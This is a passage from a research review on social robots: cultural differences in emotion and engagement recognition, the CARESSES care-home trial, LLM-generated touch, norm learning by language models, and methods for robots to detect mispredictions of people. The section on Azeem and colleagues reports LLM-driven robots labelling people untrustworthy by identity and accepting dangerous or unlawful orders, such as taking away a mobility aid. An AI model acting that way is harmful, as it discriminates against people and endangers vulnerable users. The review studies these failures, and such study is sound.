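Research on people without autism gives some reason to expect these signals to differ between cultures, but only to a limited extent. In a 2002 meta-analysis, the psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognised emotions from other cultures better than chance, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, which suggests that people can learn to read unfamiliar expressions.

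The same advantage might affect the people who supply a robot's training labels. In the 2017 study, a Japanese therapist and a Serbian therapist each rated all the children, so the researchers could have checked whether each therapist rated children from their own country differently. Rudovic and colleagues recognise that culture may influence raters but did not examine this influence. With only one rater from each country, any difference could just as well have been due to the individual therapists as to their cultures.

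Rudovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95% of American participants associated a smile with happiness, compared with 69% of participants from Sumatra. Most people in both groups made the same association, but a robot that interpreted every smile as happiness would differ from the Sumatrans' interpretation far more often than from the Americans'.

The 2024 study of 45,231 reaction videos, introduced in the previous section, also compared North America, Europe and Japan. Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition and took part in the analysis, reports high correlations between the cultures in how people experienced many specific emotions. But expressions of amusement, disgust and joy were weaker in Japan. A system trained on Americans' expressions of joy might therefore underestimate how much a Japanese viewer was enjoying a video. The therapy sessions fit this pattern,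 since the raters scored highly engaged Serbian children higher for facial expressiveness than highly engaged Japanese children (2.49 against 2.04 out of 5). However, the two groups also differed in age and severity, so this is weak support.

In *Towards Intercultural Affect Recognition*, Mathur, Adolphs and Matarić (2022) used video recordings from six cultures and found that systems trained on other cultures recognised emotional states as well as systems trained on the same culture, or better. Engineers often assume that a system works best when trained on the culture in which they will use it. The result is encouraging for places without labelled recordings, but the videos showed ordinary conversations, so it may not carry over to autistic children.

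### Engagement in conversation since 2018

Later work on engagement has found clearer differences in how people take part in conversation. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (2024) adds Japanese recordings to an earlier collection from Germany, France and the UK, in which an expert talks with a novice. Engagement ratings varied considerably with who was speaking in the European recordings, but much less in the Japanese ones. A system that had learned from the European recordings to treat silence as a sign of low engagement could easily misjudge an attentive Japanese listener.

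The two partners' engagement also tended to rise and fall together in the Japanese recordings but not in the European ones. The researchers link this to a theory that Japan is more conformist than the European countries. The recordings aren't enough to test this explanation against others, such as how well the partners knew each other. The cultural differences mostly also showed up in how accurate the prediction models were and how much they improved after transfer learning (further training on the other group).

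These findings are compatible with those of Mathur and colleagues if the muscle movements in a happy face vary less between cultures than habits of listening and taking turns. If so, faces would be a better guide than silence for a robot working in a new country. Nobody has shown this directly, because the two projects used different data and measured different things.

In October 2025, *MultiMediate ’25*, by Withanage Don, Funk and colleagues, made estimating engagement across cultures and settings the subject of a research competition. Such competitions help because every team has to test its system on the same recordings. Otherwise, it is almost impossible to compare an average ICC of 0.59 from therapy sessions in Japan and Serbia with a score from a conversation in Germany.

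Research on robots and autistic children remains comparatively small. Al-Nafjan, Alhakbani and Alabdulkareem (2023), in *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autistic Children*, worked with five Arabic-speaking children. The review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* compares the Japan–Serbia result with a study of Japanese and French children. The Japanese children had faster heart rates than the French children when interacting with a person, but not with a robot. Both groups also reported the same emotional state. A difference between two countries in ordinary therapy may therefore shrink when a robot replaces the therapist, and building that difference into the robot in advance could make its judgements worse.

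Newer models may also make it easier to adapt a robot to one child. The vision-language models in the previous section accept written instructions, so a parent could write that their daughter rocks back and forth when she is interested and goes still when she is upset. Writing this would take a minute, whereas the 2018 network needed experts to rate ten minutes of video. Whether this works is an open question. A fair test would use sessions on different days, with more than one therapist, and compare the robot's judgements with those of people who know the child well.

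## Teaching robots the customs of different cultures

The networks in the autism studies worked best once they had data from the individual child. Engineers can also give a robot information about a culture before it interacts with anyone. CARESSES, a project that European and Japanese researchers began in 2017, did this with a robot for older people. The robot started with assumptions about a cultural group and revised them based on what each person said.

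### From the group to the person

*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) says that a culturally competent robot should know characteristics that a group of people share, allow for how these vary between individuals, and account for cultural differences when it perceives, reasons and acts. The idea comes from nursing, where cultural competence means meeting patients' cultural and communication needs. The work also had a commercial motive, since *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) argues that adapting care robots to different cultures would make them easier to market abroad.

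*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a Pepper robot that was given separate stores of knowledge about English, Indian and Japanese culture. Residents said which culture they mainly belonged to. The robot might wave to an English resident and bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. It could then offer a video or a memory game on a subject the resident liked. If the resident didn't care for football, the robot remembered this and tried other sports.

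The robot also applied an answer to related subjects. If an English resident said she liked sumo wrestling, it guessed that she might enjoy other things from Japan. Bayes' theorem shows why this can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one English resident in ten has a broad interest in Japan, and that 60% of these people like sumo, compared with 5% of everyone else. Once the resident says she likes sumo, the probability that she has the broad interest rises from 10% to

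$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.57$$

If 70% of people with this interest like Japanese films, and 10% of other people do, the chance that she likes them rises from 16% to about 44%. That gives the robot a good reason to ask her about Japanese films. If it played one without asking, it would be wrong more often than right, and it would be stereotyping sumo fans instead of English people.

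### The care-home trial

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the robot in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents. The researchers screened out people with serious memory problems, poor physical health or aggressive behaviour, which left 99. Of these, 45 agreed to take part, but ten dropped out before the tests began and two more left after one or two sessions. The most common reason for declining was tiredness.

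*The CARESSES study protocol* planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture, but only 33 finished: 15 English, 15 Indian and three Japanese. With so few Japanese participants, and the Indian participants also living in England, the trial provides almost no evidence about care homes in Japan.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to a culturally informed robot, a less informed robot or their usual care. The less informed robot had no information about the resident's culture, used a smaller and more general store of knowledge, and did not apply a resident's answers to related subjects. It might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about sumo or Bollywood. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call their families. In the second week, both robots began adapting to what residents had told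 them.

| Average score, before → after | Informed robot (12 people) | Less informed robot (11) | No robot (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Mental health overall (0 to 100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Loneliness (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence, after one week → two weeks (0 to 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

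Emotional wellbeing improved significantly with the informed robot compared with usual care (p = .019), and also when the researchers combined the two robot groups (p = .031). But most of the gap came from a fall of 15 points among residents without a robot. The standard deviation of their scores also rose from 12.7 to 30.0, so a few people who became very unhappy may account for much of the fall. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot.

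The published tables contain 24 comparisons with usual care. Chance alone would produce about one result below the .05 threshold in that many tests. The two significant results also concern the same outcome and use the same comparison group of ten residents without a robot. Loneliness and physical health did not change significantly.

The comparison between the two robots gives only weak evidence that the cultural knowledge helped. The difference in overall mental health fell just short of significance, with a p-value of either .054 or .065, because the paper's text and table assign these figures to different comparisons. At the end, residents rated the informed robot's cultural competence only 1.15 points higher than the other robot's, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −2 to +4 points. Both ratings rose in the second week, by 1.6 points for the informed robot and 1.8 for the other.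 This is consistent with residents valuing being listened to, though they may also just have become used to the machine.

With groups this small, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the robots only if that difference was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Even if the informed robot had clearly done better, it would have been hard to attribute this to its cultural knowledge, because it also had more to talk about. A better comparison would be with a robot that had as many subjects to choose from but simply asked residents what they liked.

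### Touches written by a language model

Compiling knowledge about every culture would take people a lot of work, but a language model could do it in seconds. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) tested this idea on touch. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to describe touches on the bare forearm that would express 12 emotions in a Chinese, Belgian or unspecified setting. For anger, the suggestions included a swift slap on the back of the hand in a Belgian setting and a quick, firm drag down the arm in a Chinese one.

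Ninety people judged the descriptions. Half of the 36 Chinese participants read descriptions written for a Chinese setting, and half read those written for a Belgian one. The researchers split the 36 Belgian participants the same way. The other 18 participants, whose cultural background was unspecified, read descriptions for an unspecified setting. Each participant read 36 descriptions, and for each one chose the emotion from a list of 12, or "none of these", and decided whether the touch was appropriate. Half of each group imagined a robot touching a person, and half imagined a person touching a robot.

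| Who judged which touches | Emotions recognised better than chance | Inappropriate when a robot touches a person | Inappropriate when a person touches a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese people, Chinese setting | 6 of 12 | 29.3% | 12.0% |
| Belgians, Belgian setting | 6 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Belgians, Chinese setting | 1 or 2 | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Chinese people, Belgian setting | 1 or 2 | 34.6% | 30.2% |
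| Unspecified background and setting | 6 | 26.9% | 10.2% |

When the setting matched the participants' background, they recognised anger, fear, love, gratitude, sympathy and surprise better than chance. Chance was about 8%, and the success rates ranged from 20% for gratitude to 59% for anger, both among Belgians. One mismatched group recognised only one emotion and the other only two, but the paper is inconsistent about which group recognised more. The mismatched Belgians gave 17 correct answers out of 54 for anger, or 31.5%, yet the table prints that percentage beside the Chinese group, so the two groups' results were probably swapped.

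People with an unspecified background recognised the same six emotions from descriptions that mentioned no culture. No Chinese or Belgian participants read those descriptions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have understood them just as well. If they would have, the cultural instructions would have added nothing for the intended readers and made the touches harder for everyone else to understand.

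The direction of touch mattered about as much as the culture. Across all groups, participants called 32% of the touches inappropriate when a robot touched a person, but 17% when a person touched a robot. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the counts, abstract and conclusion support the figures given here. Only nine people in each group judged each direction, so a few strict participants could have shifted the percentages. The gap was smallest among Chinese participants reading about a Belgian setting, who disapproved of both directions almost equally.

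Participants could understand a touch and still consider it inappropriate. They could tell that a sharp pinch meant anger, for example, and some objected to fingertips stroking the arm, which they understood as love. Giving robots better cultural information would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a robot could follow local customs and still touch people in ways they don't want.

Participants in the experiment read short texts in English, which was not their native language, and imagined the touch rather than feeling it. A real robot's hand could be cold, press too hard or seem gentler than its description. The results also don't show that people in China or Belgium actually touch one another in these ways, since readers can easily recognise a description that matches a cliché they know.

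### How a description becomes a stereotype

A language model learns about a culture from what people have written about it, and people tend to write about what is distinctive. A guidebook may explain how deeply to bow at a business meeting without mentioning that some colleagues just nod. Even when a model's information is correct on average, a robot can turn it into a stereotype by applying it to everyone from that culture.

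Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models with a common method for choosing a robot's actions. The robot has a fixed list of options $l$ and an instruction $i$ that describes the situation and the person. It chooses

$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_l\, p(l \mid i)$$

where $p(l \mid i)$ is the probability that the model gives to an option as the continuation of the instruction. For example, the instruction might ask whether to stand close to a German person, at a moderate distance or far away. Suppose the model gives these options probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and that these happen to match what Germans prefer. The robot will stand at a moderate distance from every German, which is wrong for half of them. The model's probabilities reflect the variety among Germans, but the robot's behaviour doesn't.

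The distance task was based on earlier research in which a robot kept different distances according to people's assumed cultural preferences. In other tasks, the model chose a facial expression for the robot, judged how far to trust a co-worker or decided how urgently someone needed rescuing. It also chose between two people, for instance when asking for help with laundry or a heavy box. In the tasks with two people, the researchers averaged the results over both orders, because a model might favour whoever comes first. They repeated the tasks with people described by gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and nationality, covering 24 nationalities.

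The models discriminated, labelling people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In separate safety tests, the models accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as to take away someone's mobility aid. Azeem and colleagues conclude that every model they tested failed.

The tests used text rather than a moving robot. The researchers also deliberately mentioned people's identity where it was irrelevant, to see what would happen if a developer allowed this. The results therefore don't show how often a robot in use would discriminate, and newer models may choose differently. But judging a stranger's trustworthiness by nationality would still be unreasonable.

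Cultural assumptions are much easier to defend when the person can notice them and object. In CARESSES, a resident who disliked football could say so and lose only a moment. But a worker whom a robot trusts less because of an ethnic label may never find out, and so can't correct the mistake.

### Learning norms from repeated conversations

A robot might avoid some of these assumptions by learning customs as a newcomer does, from how people respond. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested language models on this kind of learning. Its 1,264 scenarios are set in China (114), France (216), Japan (359), New Zealand (333) and Saudi Arabia (242). In each scenario, a small language model tries to get a character played by a larger model to agree to a request. The character agrees only if the small model follows a local norm that nobody has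 explained to it.

After the conversation, the larger model scores the learner 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it. In the most successful method, the learner then writes down the norm it infers, such as presenting a business card with both hands, and uses these notes in later conversations. The researchers ran each culture's 50 scenarios three times. The table shows the results for the best learner, Google's Gemma4-E4B.

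| Average score (−1 to 1) | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| France | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Japan | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| New Zealand | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Notes helped all six models tested, though two still had negative average scores. Most of the improvement came by the second conversation. Models that updated their memory after every remark improved less consistently than those that updated it only at the end, perhaps because they gave too much weight to single remarks.

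Part of the gain came from repeating the same scenarios. When Gemma4-E4B used its notes, its score rose by 0.21 points in repeated scenarios but by 0.12 in new scenarios from the same culture. A smaller test, with only 15 scenarios, gives better evidence that the model was learning and not just remembering its training. Liu and colleagues reversed familiar norms, so that, for example, people had to show respect to children instead of elders. The model could hardly have learned these norms from ordinary text, but notes still raised the average score from −0.42 to −0.03.

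The models did not always follow norms they could describe. The norms they wrote down were closer to the real ones for China than for New Zealand, yet the models behaved worst in the Chinese and Japanese scenarios and best in the New Zealand ones. A robot that can explain a custom correctly might therefore still break it.

These experiments tested dialogue without robots, so the learners did not have to keep a suitable distance, move at the right moment or recognise an awkward glance. They also received a score after every conversation. In everyday life, people rarely rate each other's manners, and someone whom a robot has offended may simply avoid it, leaving the robot with little to learn from.

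Some of the scenarios also contained stereotypes, even though the system was meant to teach cultural sensitivity. Another language model had written the scenarios from norms collected by people. Evaluators from the five cultures checked 100 of them and found stereotypes in 10, mostly about the roles of Japanese women. If the sample is representative, about 70 to 220 of the 1,264 scenarios contain stereotypes.

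The method is also harder to apply to real people. Each character in the simulation follows the norm that the researchers chose for its country, so what the learner discovers from one Japanese character is a good guide to similar situations with others. Real people vary more, so a robot that recorded "Japanese people prefer formal greetings" after meeting one formal person would be creating a new stereotype from one example. It would be safer to record "Mrs Sato prefers formal greetings" and generalise only after meeting many people.

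### Nationality or personal values

Researchers disagree about whether nationality is a useful variable. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Marchesi and colleagues found that people's individual cultural values predicted their social inclusion of robots better than nationality did. Li and colleagues found that people in the United States and China differed in how independently they wanted a robot to act.

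Both findings could be right. Suppose nationality affects people's responses to a robot only through their values. If the correlation between nationality and a value is 0.4, and the correlation between that value and the response is 0.5, then the correlation between nationality and the response is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

The value then explains 25% of the variation in responses and nationality explains 4%. A large study would find a difference between the countries, but nationality would not help predict the responses of someone whose values were already known.

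In Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan looked at a picture of a cleaning robot and said whether they would accept such robots in their city. Germans gave an average of 5.74 out of 7 and Japanese participants 5.44 (p = .045). This runs against Japan's reputation as a country fond of robots, but the difference is very small. The share of variation that nationality explains can be calculated from the test statistic $t$ and its degrees of freedom $d$:

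$$R^2 = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + d} = \frac{2.01^2}{2.01^2 + 334.77} \approx 0.012$$

Nationality explained about 1% of the variation in acceptance. It mattered more for some other answers, and explained about 7% of the variation in how emotionally threatening people found the robot. Japanese participants rated it as more threatening (3.19 against 2.38 out of 7).

Zeng and colleagues also examined what influenced acceptance, and found that trust and other people's attitudes had the largest overall effect in both countries. Usefulness, interest and anger appeared to affect acceptance directly only in Germany, while trust, surprise and fear appeared to do so only in Japan. These lists may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers kept a link if it appeared in more than half of 5,000 reanalyses of resampled data. A link that appeared in 51% for one country and 49% for the other would look like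 a cultural difference. The analysis also inferred causes from a single survey, without changing anything about the robot.

In their own survey, Londoño and colleagues asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four types of care robot. Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive, especially about robots that would carry supplies or do heavy physical work. They shared many ethical concerns but differed more in how they interpreted and ranked them. The researchers again used country and language to represent culture, so the survey can't show whether personal values would have explained the differences better.

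### When to assume and when to ask

Group defaults are most useful at a first meeting, as in the calculation for autistic children, because the robot has to choose a language and a greeting. A robot without explicit cultural defaults will still follow the habits that dominate its training data. Before they had learned anything from a conversation, the models in Liu and colleagues' simulation were best at behaving like New Zealanders. Defaults also spare people dozens of questions, which matters for a tired care-home resident or someone who finds it hard to speak.

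How much a default helps depends on the custom. If group membership explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in what people want, knowing the group multiplies a robot's typical error by

$$\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

Knowing whether a person is German or Japanese reduces the error in predicting their rating of acceptance by only 0.6%, which hardly justifies asking their nationality. For the feeling of threat, the error falls by about 4%. But if nearly everyone in one group bows and nearly everyone in another shakes hands, group membership might explain 80% of the variance in greetings ($R^2 = 0.8$), and knowing it would reduce the error by more than half. It therefore makes sense for a robot to use defaults for a few conventions that most of a group share, and to learn preferences such as distance, touch and conversation topics from the individual.

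Who decides which culture a person belongs to also matters. The Indian residents in CARESSES lived in English care homes, so a robot that relied on its location would have treated them as English. Asking residents which culture they identified with avoided this mistake, though someone with an Indian mother and an English father would still have had to pick one. A robot that guessed a person's culture from their face or accent would make more mistakes and cause more offence.

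National defaults are especially hard to choose in the United Arab Emirates, where people of more than 200 nationalities live and work. For *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*, Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in Dubai whose organisations had used robots to serve customers. Several wanted robots that could speak many languages, which is a way to adapt to people without assuming anything about their values.

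One interviewee had used the same delivery robot at the Expo 2020 world's fair and in a residential area of Dubai. At the fair, visitors constantly stopped the robot to play with it. If it tried to go around them, they kept playing, so it worked best to stand still until they got bored. This supports the earlier suggestion that giving way can prolong such a game. In the residential area, where the robot worked for a year and a half, people mostly left it alone to make its deliveries. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the setting can sometimes be a better guide to how people will treat a robot than their cultural background.

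Learning from each person has drawbacks too. The robot has to store personal information, and people have to put up with its early mistakes. A polite resident may also say she enjoys a subject that bores her, and the robot will then bring it up every day. The robot should therefore treat an answer as provisional, as it does a group default, and make it easy for people to correct what it has learned.

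### Who takes part in the studies

Good defaults require data from many groups, but researchers have studied only a few in depth. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies most research participants come from.

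Only 259 of the studies reported where they took place, and 74 reported the participants' nationalities. The reported locations included the United States 112 times, Japan 42 times and Germany 18 times. About three-quarters of reported locations were in Western countries. Participants were also unusually well educated. Of the 270 studies with clear information on education, 239 included highly educated people.

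For 9,977 participants in 68 studies, Seaborn and colleagues could count people by nationality. They compared each country's share of participants with its share of the world's population:

$$\psi = \frac{n_c / n}{N_c / N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of participants from the country, $n$ is the number from all countries, and $N_c$ and $N$ are the populations of the country and the world. A value of 1 means the country is represented in proportion to its population. The United States supplied 6,363 participants, or 64%, but has about 4% of the world's people, so its value is about 15. India supplied 171 and has a value of about 0.1. Only 5.4% of participants came from countries that are not high-income.

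These figures cover the small minority of studies that reported nationalities, so the true mix could be different. One large study can also greatly change a country's value, which may be why Ireland, with 213 participants, was the most over-represented country. The count covers one conference and stops in 2022, but in 2026 Londoño and colleagues still described people outside the "developed world" as underrepresented in research on care robots.

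Many papers don't say who took part, so nobody can check whether their averages hide poor results for some groups. Recruiting participants from every country in proportion to its population would not be enough to fix this, because they could still all be engineering students, who may have more in common with one another than with older people in their own countries.

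## Detecting that a person is not behaving as predicted

However carefully designers choose a robot's cultural defaults, the robot will meet people who don't fit them. It can do less harm if it quickly notices that its model of human behaviour is failing. One way to notice is to calculate how improbable a person's latest action was under the model.

### Measuring surprise

Many robots use a noisily rational model of people, in which a person usually does what suits their purpose but sometimes does something else. Suppose a robot knows which door someone is walking towards. It gives each possible step $u$ from position $x$ a value $Q(x, u)$, which is minus the total distance the person would walk if they began with that step. The probability of the step is then

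$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x, u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x, u')}}$$

where the sum covers all the steps the person could take. If $\beta$ is 0, every step is equally likely. The larger $\beta$ is, the more certain the robot is that the person will take the shortest route.

Researchers traditionally called $\beta$ the person's rationality. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot cannot detect is behaving sensibly, and the robot's model is wrong because it leaves out the puddle.

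The robot does not fix $\beta$ in advance. It considers several values and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each step. As an example, suppose the person can either walk straight to the door or take a detour that is one metre longer, so the two values of $Q$ differ by 1. The robot considers only $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and starts with a 90% belief in 5. The probability of a detour is $1/(1 + e^5) \approx 0.007$ if $\beta$ is 5, and $1/(1 + e^{0.1}) \approx 0.475$ if $\beta$ is 0.1. When the person takes the detour, the belief in 5 falls to

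$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0067}{0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.1 \times 0.475} \approx 0.11$$

After a single unexpected detour, the robot has lost most of its confidence in its model of the person. The predicted chance of another detour rises from about 5% to 42%, so the robot now has to plan for both routes. Its confidence recovers slowly, and the person would have to take seven direct steps in a row to bring it back above 90%. Fisac and colleagues also give old evidence less weight over time, because a model that fitted someone a minute ago may not fit them now.

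### Walking around a spill

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk in a simulation while a small drone flew to a goal in the same space. The drone's planner rejected any point on its path where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. They compared the adaptive drone with two others whose confidence in the model was fixed, one at a high value ($\beta = 10$) and one at a low value ($\beta = 0.05$).

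All three drones performed similarly when people walked straight to a goal the drones knew about. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' maps, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goals. When people visited two known goals and then walked to an unknown one, the three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive drone finished several seconds sooner.

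Oddly, the drone that always treated its predictions as uncertain came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because a very vague prediction can make every place look safe. The drone's flying area was 3.66 metres square. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance that they are in any particular 30-centimetre square is $0.3^2 / 3.66^2$, or about 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit. The real planner also allowed for the drone drifting off its path, which raises this figure, so the explanation is only a guess. Still, it gives designers a reason not to assume that less certain predictions always make a robot more cautious.

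The recorded walkers could not react to the simulated drone, and the model also assumes that people ignore the robot. If children blocked a robot that used this method, as they blocked the patrol robot in Osaka, it would rightly lose confidence in its model of shoppers. However, low confidence only spreads the predictions over all directions, as if each child were wandering at random, so the robot would still underestimate the chance of being blocked again.

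### Corrections that fit no explanation

People also act in ways a robot doesn't predict when they try to teach it. For example, the designers of a robot arm that carries coffee to a table might give it a list of things a person could care about, such as the height of the cup above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out which preference would best explain the push and changes its behaviour to match. But if the person is trying to keep the cup upright, and tilt is not on the list, the robot cannot find the correct explanation. The push probably also raises or lowers the cup a little, so the robot wrongly learns that the person cares about its height.

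Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for such cases by asking how efficient the push was. They compare the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about. The estimated confidence is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

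where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is a constant that reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose $k/2\lambda$ is 1 and a push of strength 4 would have been enough to lower the cup. Someone who pushes with strength 4.1 gives a confidence of 1/0.81, or about 1.2. Someone who pushes with strength 5, mostly sideways, gives 1/9, or about 0.1, because lowering the cup was probably not the aim. The robot then learns less from the push the less likely it is that anything on its list explains it.

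Twelve people tried the method on a real robot arm. In two tasks they corrected something on the robot's list, and the method performed about as well as one that learned fully from every push (p = .9991). In the other two, they corrected something missing from the list. There the method kept the arm's movements significantly closer to the intended ones (p = .001), and participants reported less unwanted learning (p = .0046). But they did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the tasks better. This is unsurprising, since the method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson.

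The twelve participants were aged 18 to 30, ten had a technical background, and the researchers told all of them what to correct. This matters because the method cannot distinguish an incomplete list from a person who doesn't push in the way the model assumes. Someone with a tremor or a weak arm may push inefficiently even when they care about something on the list. The robot would then learn less from them than from other people, although they may have the greatest need for it to adapt.

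How the robot should respond to low confidence depends on the task. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that the robot stop and ask when a misunderstanding could be critical, and ignore the input when it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences. Otherwise it can learn in proportion to its confidence, as in the experiment.

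### People who change their minds

A person can also fit the robot's model and then change their intention. If the robot assumes that intentions never change, old evidence can prevent it from noticing. Suppose each observation is nine times as likely if a worker wants to work alone as if the worker wants help. After ten such observations, the odds are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, and it would take ten equally strong observations in the other direction to bring them back to even. If the robot instead allows a 5% chance that the worker changes their mind between observations, the probability it assigns to "wants to work alone" before each new observation can never exceed 95%. Two observations in the other direction are then enough for it to conclude that the worker more likely wants help.

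*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that uses this kind of update while assembling parts with a person. The person lines up two parts and the robot pushes them together. The robot continuously estimates which parts the person is working on and whether they want to guide its arm by hand. If it infers that they do, it reaches towards them, but it keeps checking that inference and returns to its own work if it was wrong. The researchers report that users trusted this system more than the alternatives they tested. Such a check suits any robot that acts on a guess about someone's wishes, if the first action is easy to undo. Reaching towards a worker who didn't ask for it is usually a minor mistake, but it could alarm someone who is already afraid of the arm.

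### Mispredictions that matter

Many wrong predictions do no harm. A delivery robot may expect a man at the far end of a corridor to turn left when he turns right, and drive the same route either way. Stopping or retraining for every such error wastes time. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, therefore look for mispredictions that led the robot to choose badly. Their measure is regret, which compares the robot's choice with the best one it could have made if it had known what people would do:

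$$\text{Reg}_t = \max_{a} P(a \mid \hat{a}^H_t, \hat{s}_t, C) - P(\hat{a}^R_t \mid \hat{a}^H_t, \hat{s}_t, C)$$

Here $\hat{a}^R_t$ is what the robot did, $\hat{a}^H_t$ is what the people did, $\hat{s}_t$ is the situation and $C$ is the setting, such as the road map. $P$ is the probability the robot's planner would assign to an action if it were given the people's actual movements. When the planner scores actions with a reward $R$, this probability is proportional to $e^R$.

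For example, a robot drives on because it predicts that a child will stand still, but the child runs in front of it. In hindsight, waiting has a reward of 2 and driving on has a reward of 0, so their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the regret is 0.76. If the child had run away from the robot instead, the prediction would have been just as wrong, but driving on would have been the best choice, so the regret would have been 0.

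Using probabilities makes different settings easier to compare. In one simulated scene, a car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, and collided. In another, the car swerved hard at a junction to avoid traffic. The plain difference in reward was almost the same in both scenes (11.4 and 11.7), but the collision was clearly worse on the probability version (0.56 against 0.34).

Nakamura and colleagues measured regret in 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each and picked out the 20 with the highest values. Only 35% of these were also among the 20 with the largest prediction errors. One drive had a large error mainly because the car kept mispredicting a vehicle far away. They also tested a small wheeled robot with a real pedestrian. Regret was 0.078 when the robot predicted correctly, 0.053 when it predicted wrongly but still reached its goal, and 0.307 when a wrong prediction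 led to a collision.

They then retrained the car's prediction model on different selections from 76 of the drives and tested it on the other 20, three of which were high-regret scenes.

| Drives used for retraining | Prediction error, high-regret scenes | Collision cost, 3 high-regret scenes | Collision cost, 17 other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
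| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.2 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.2 | 0.49 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret drives reduced the collision cost by 65% in the high-regret scenes, far more than retraining on 20 random drives did. Nakamura and colleagues describe the result as competitive with retraining on all the drives, with 77% less data (or 74% less, counted in drives). The prediction errors were nearly equal, but the remaining collision cost in the high-regret scenes was about three times as high as after retraining on all the drives. There were only three such scenes, so neither comparison of collision costs is precise. Selecting drives by regret makes most sense when a company has far more recordings than it can train on.

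Regret can be calculated without labelling anyone's emotions or culture, which makes it useful for robots that work among people. A company could search a year of recordings for moments when people's behaviour made its robots choose badly, and might find that many involve children at play. But regret only reflects outcomes that the robot's planner gives weight to. If the planner gives no weight to frightening people, a robot that passes close to a terrified visitor without touching them has a regret of zero. The calculation also assumes people's movements would have stayed the same, although the visitor might have moved differently if the robot had slowed down. And because it requires knowing what people did next, Nakamura and colleagues used it only after the event, when it can help improve the next version of a robot but is too late to stop the current one.

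### Monitoring a learned policy

A vision-language-action model may not separately predict what people will do, in which case the robot has no $\beta$ to lower. A run-time monitor can instead check the policy for signs of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation from March 2026, includes one such monitor, Sentinel, which was first published in 2024.

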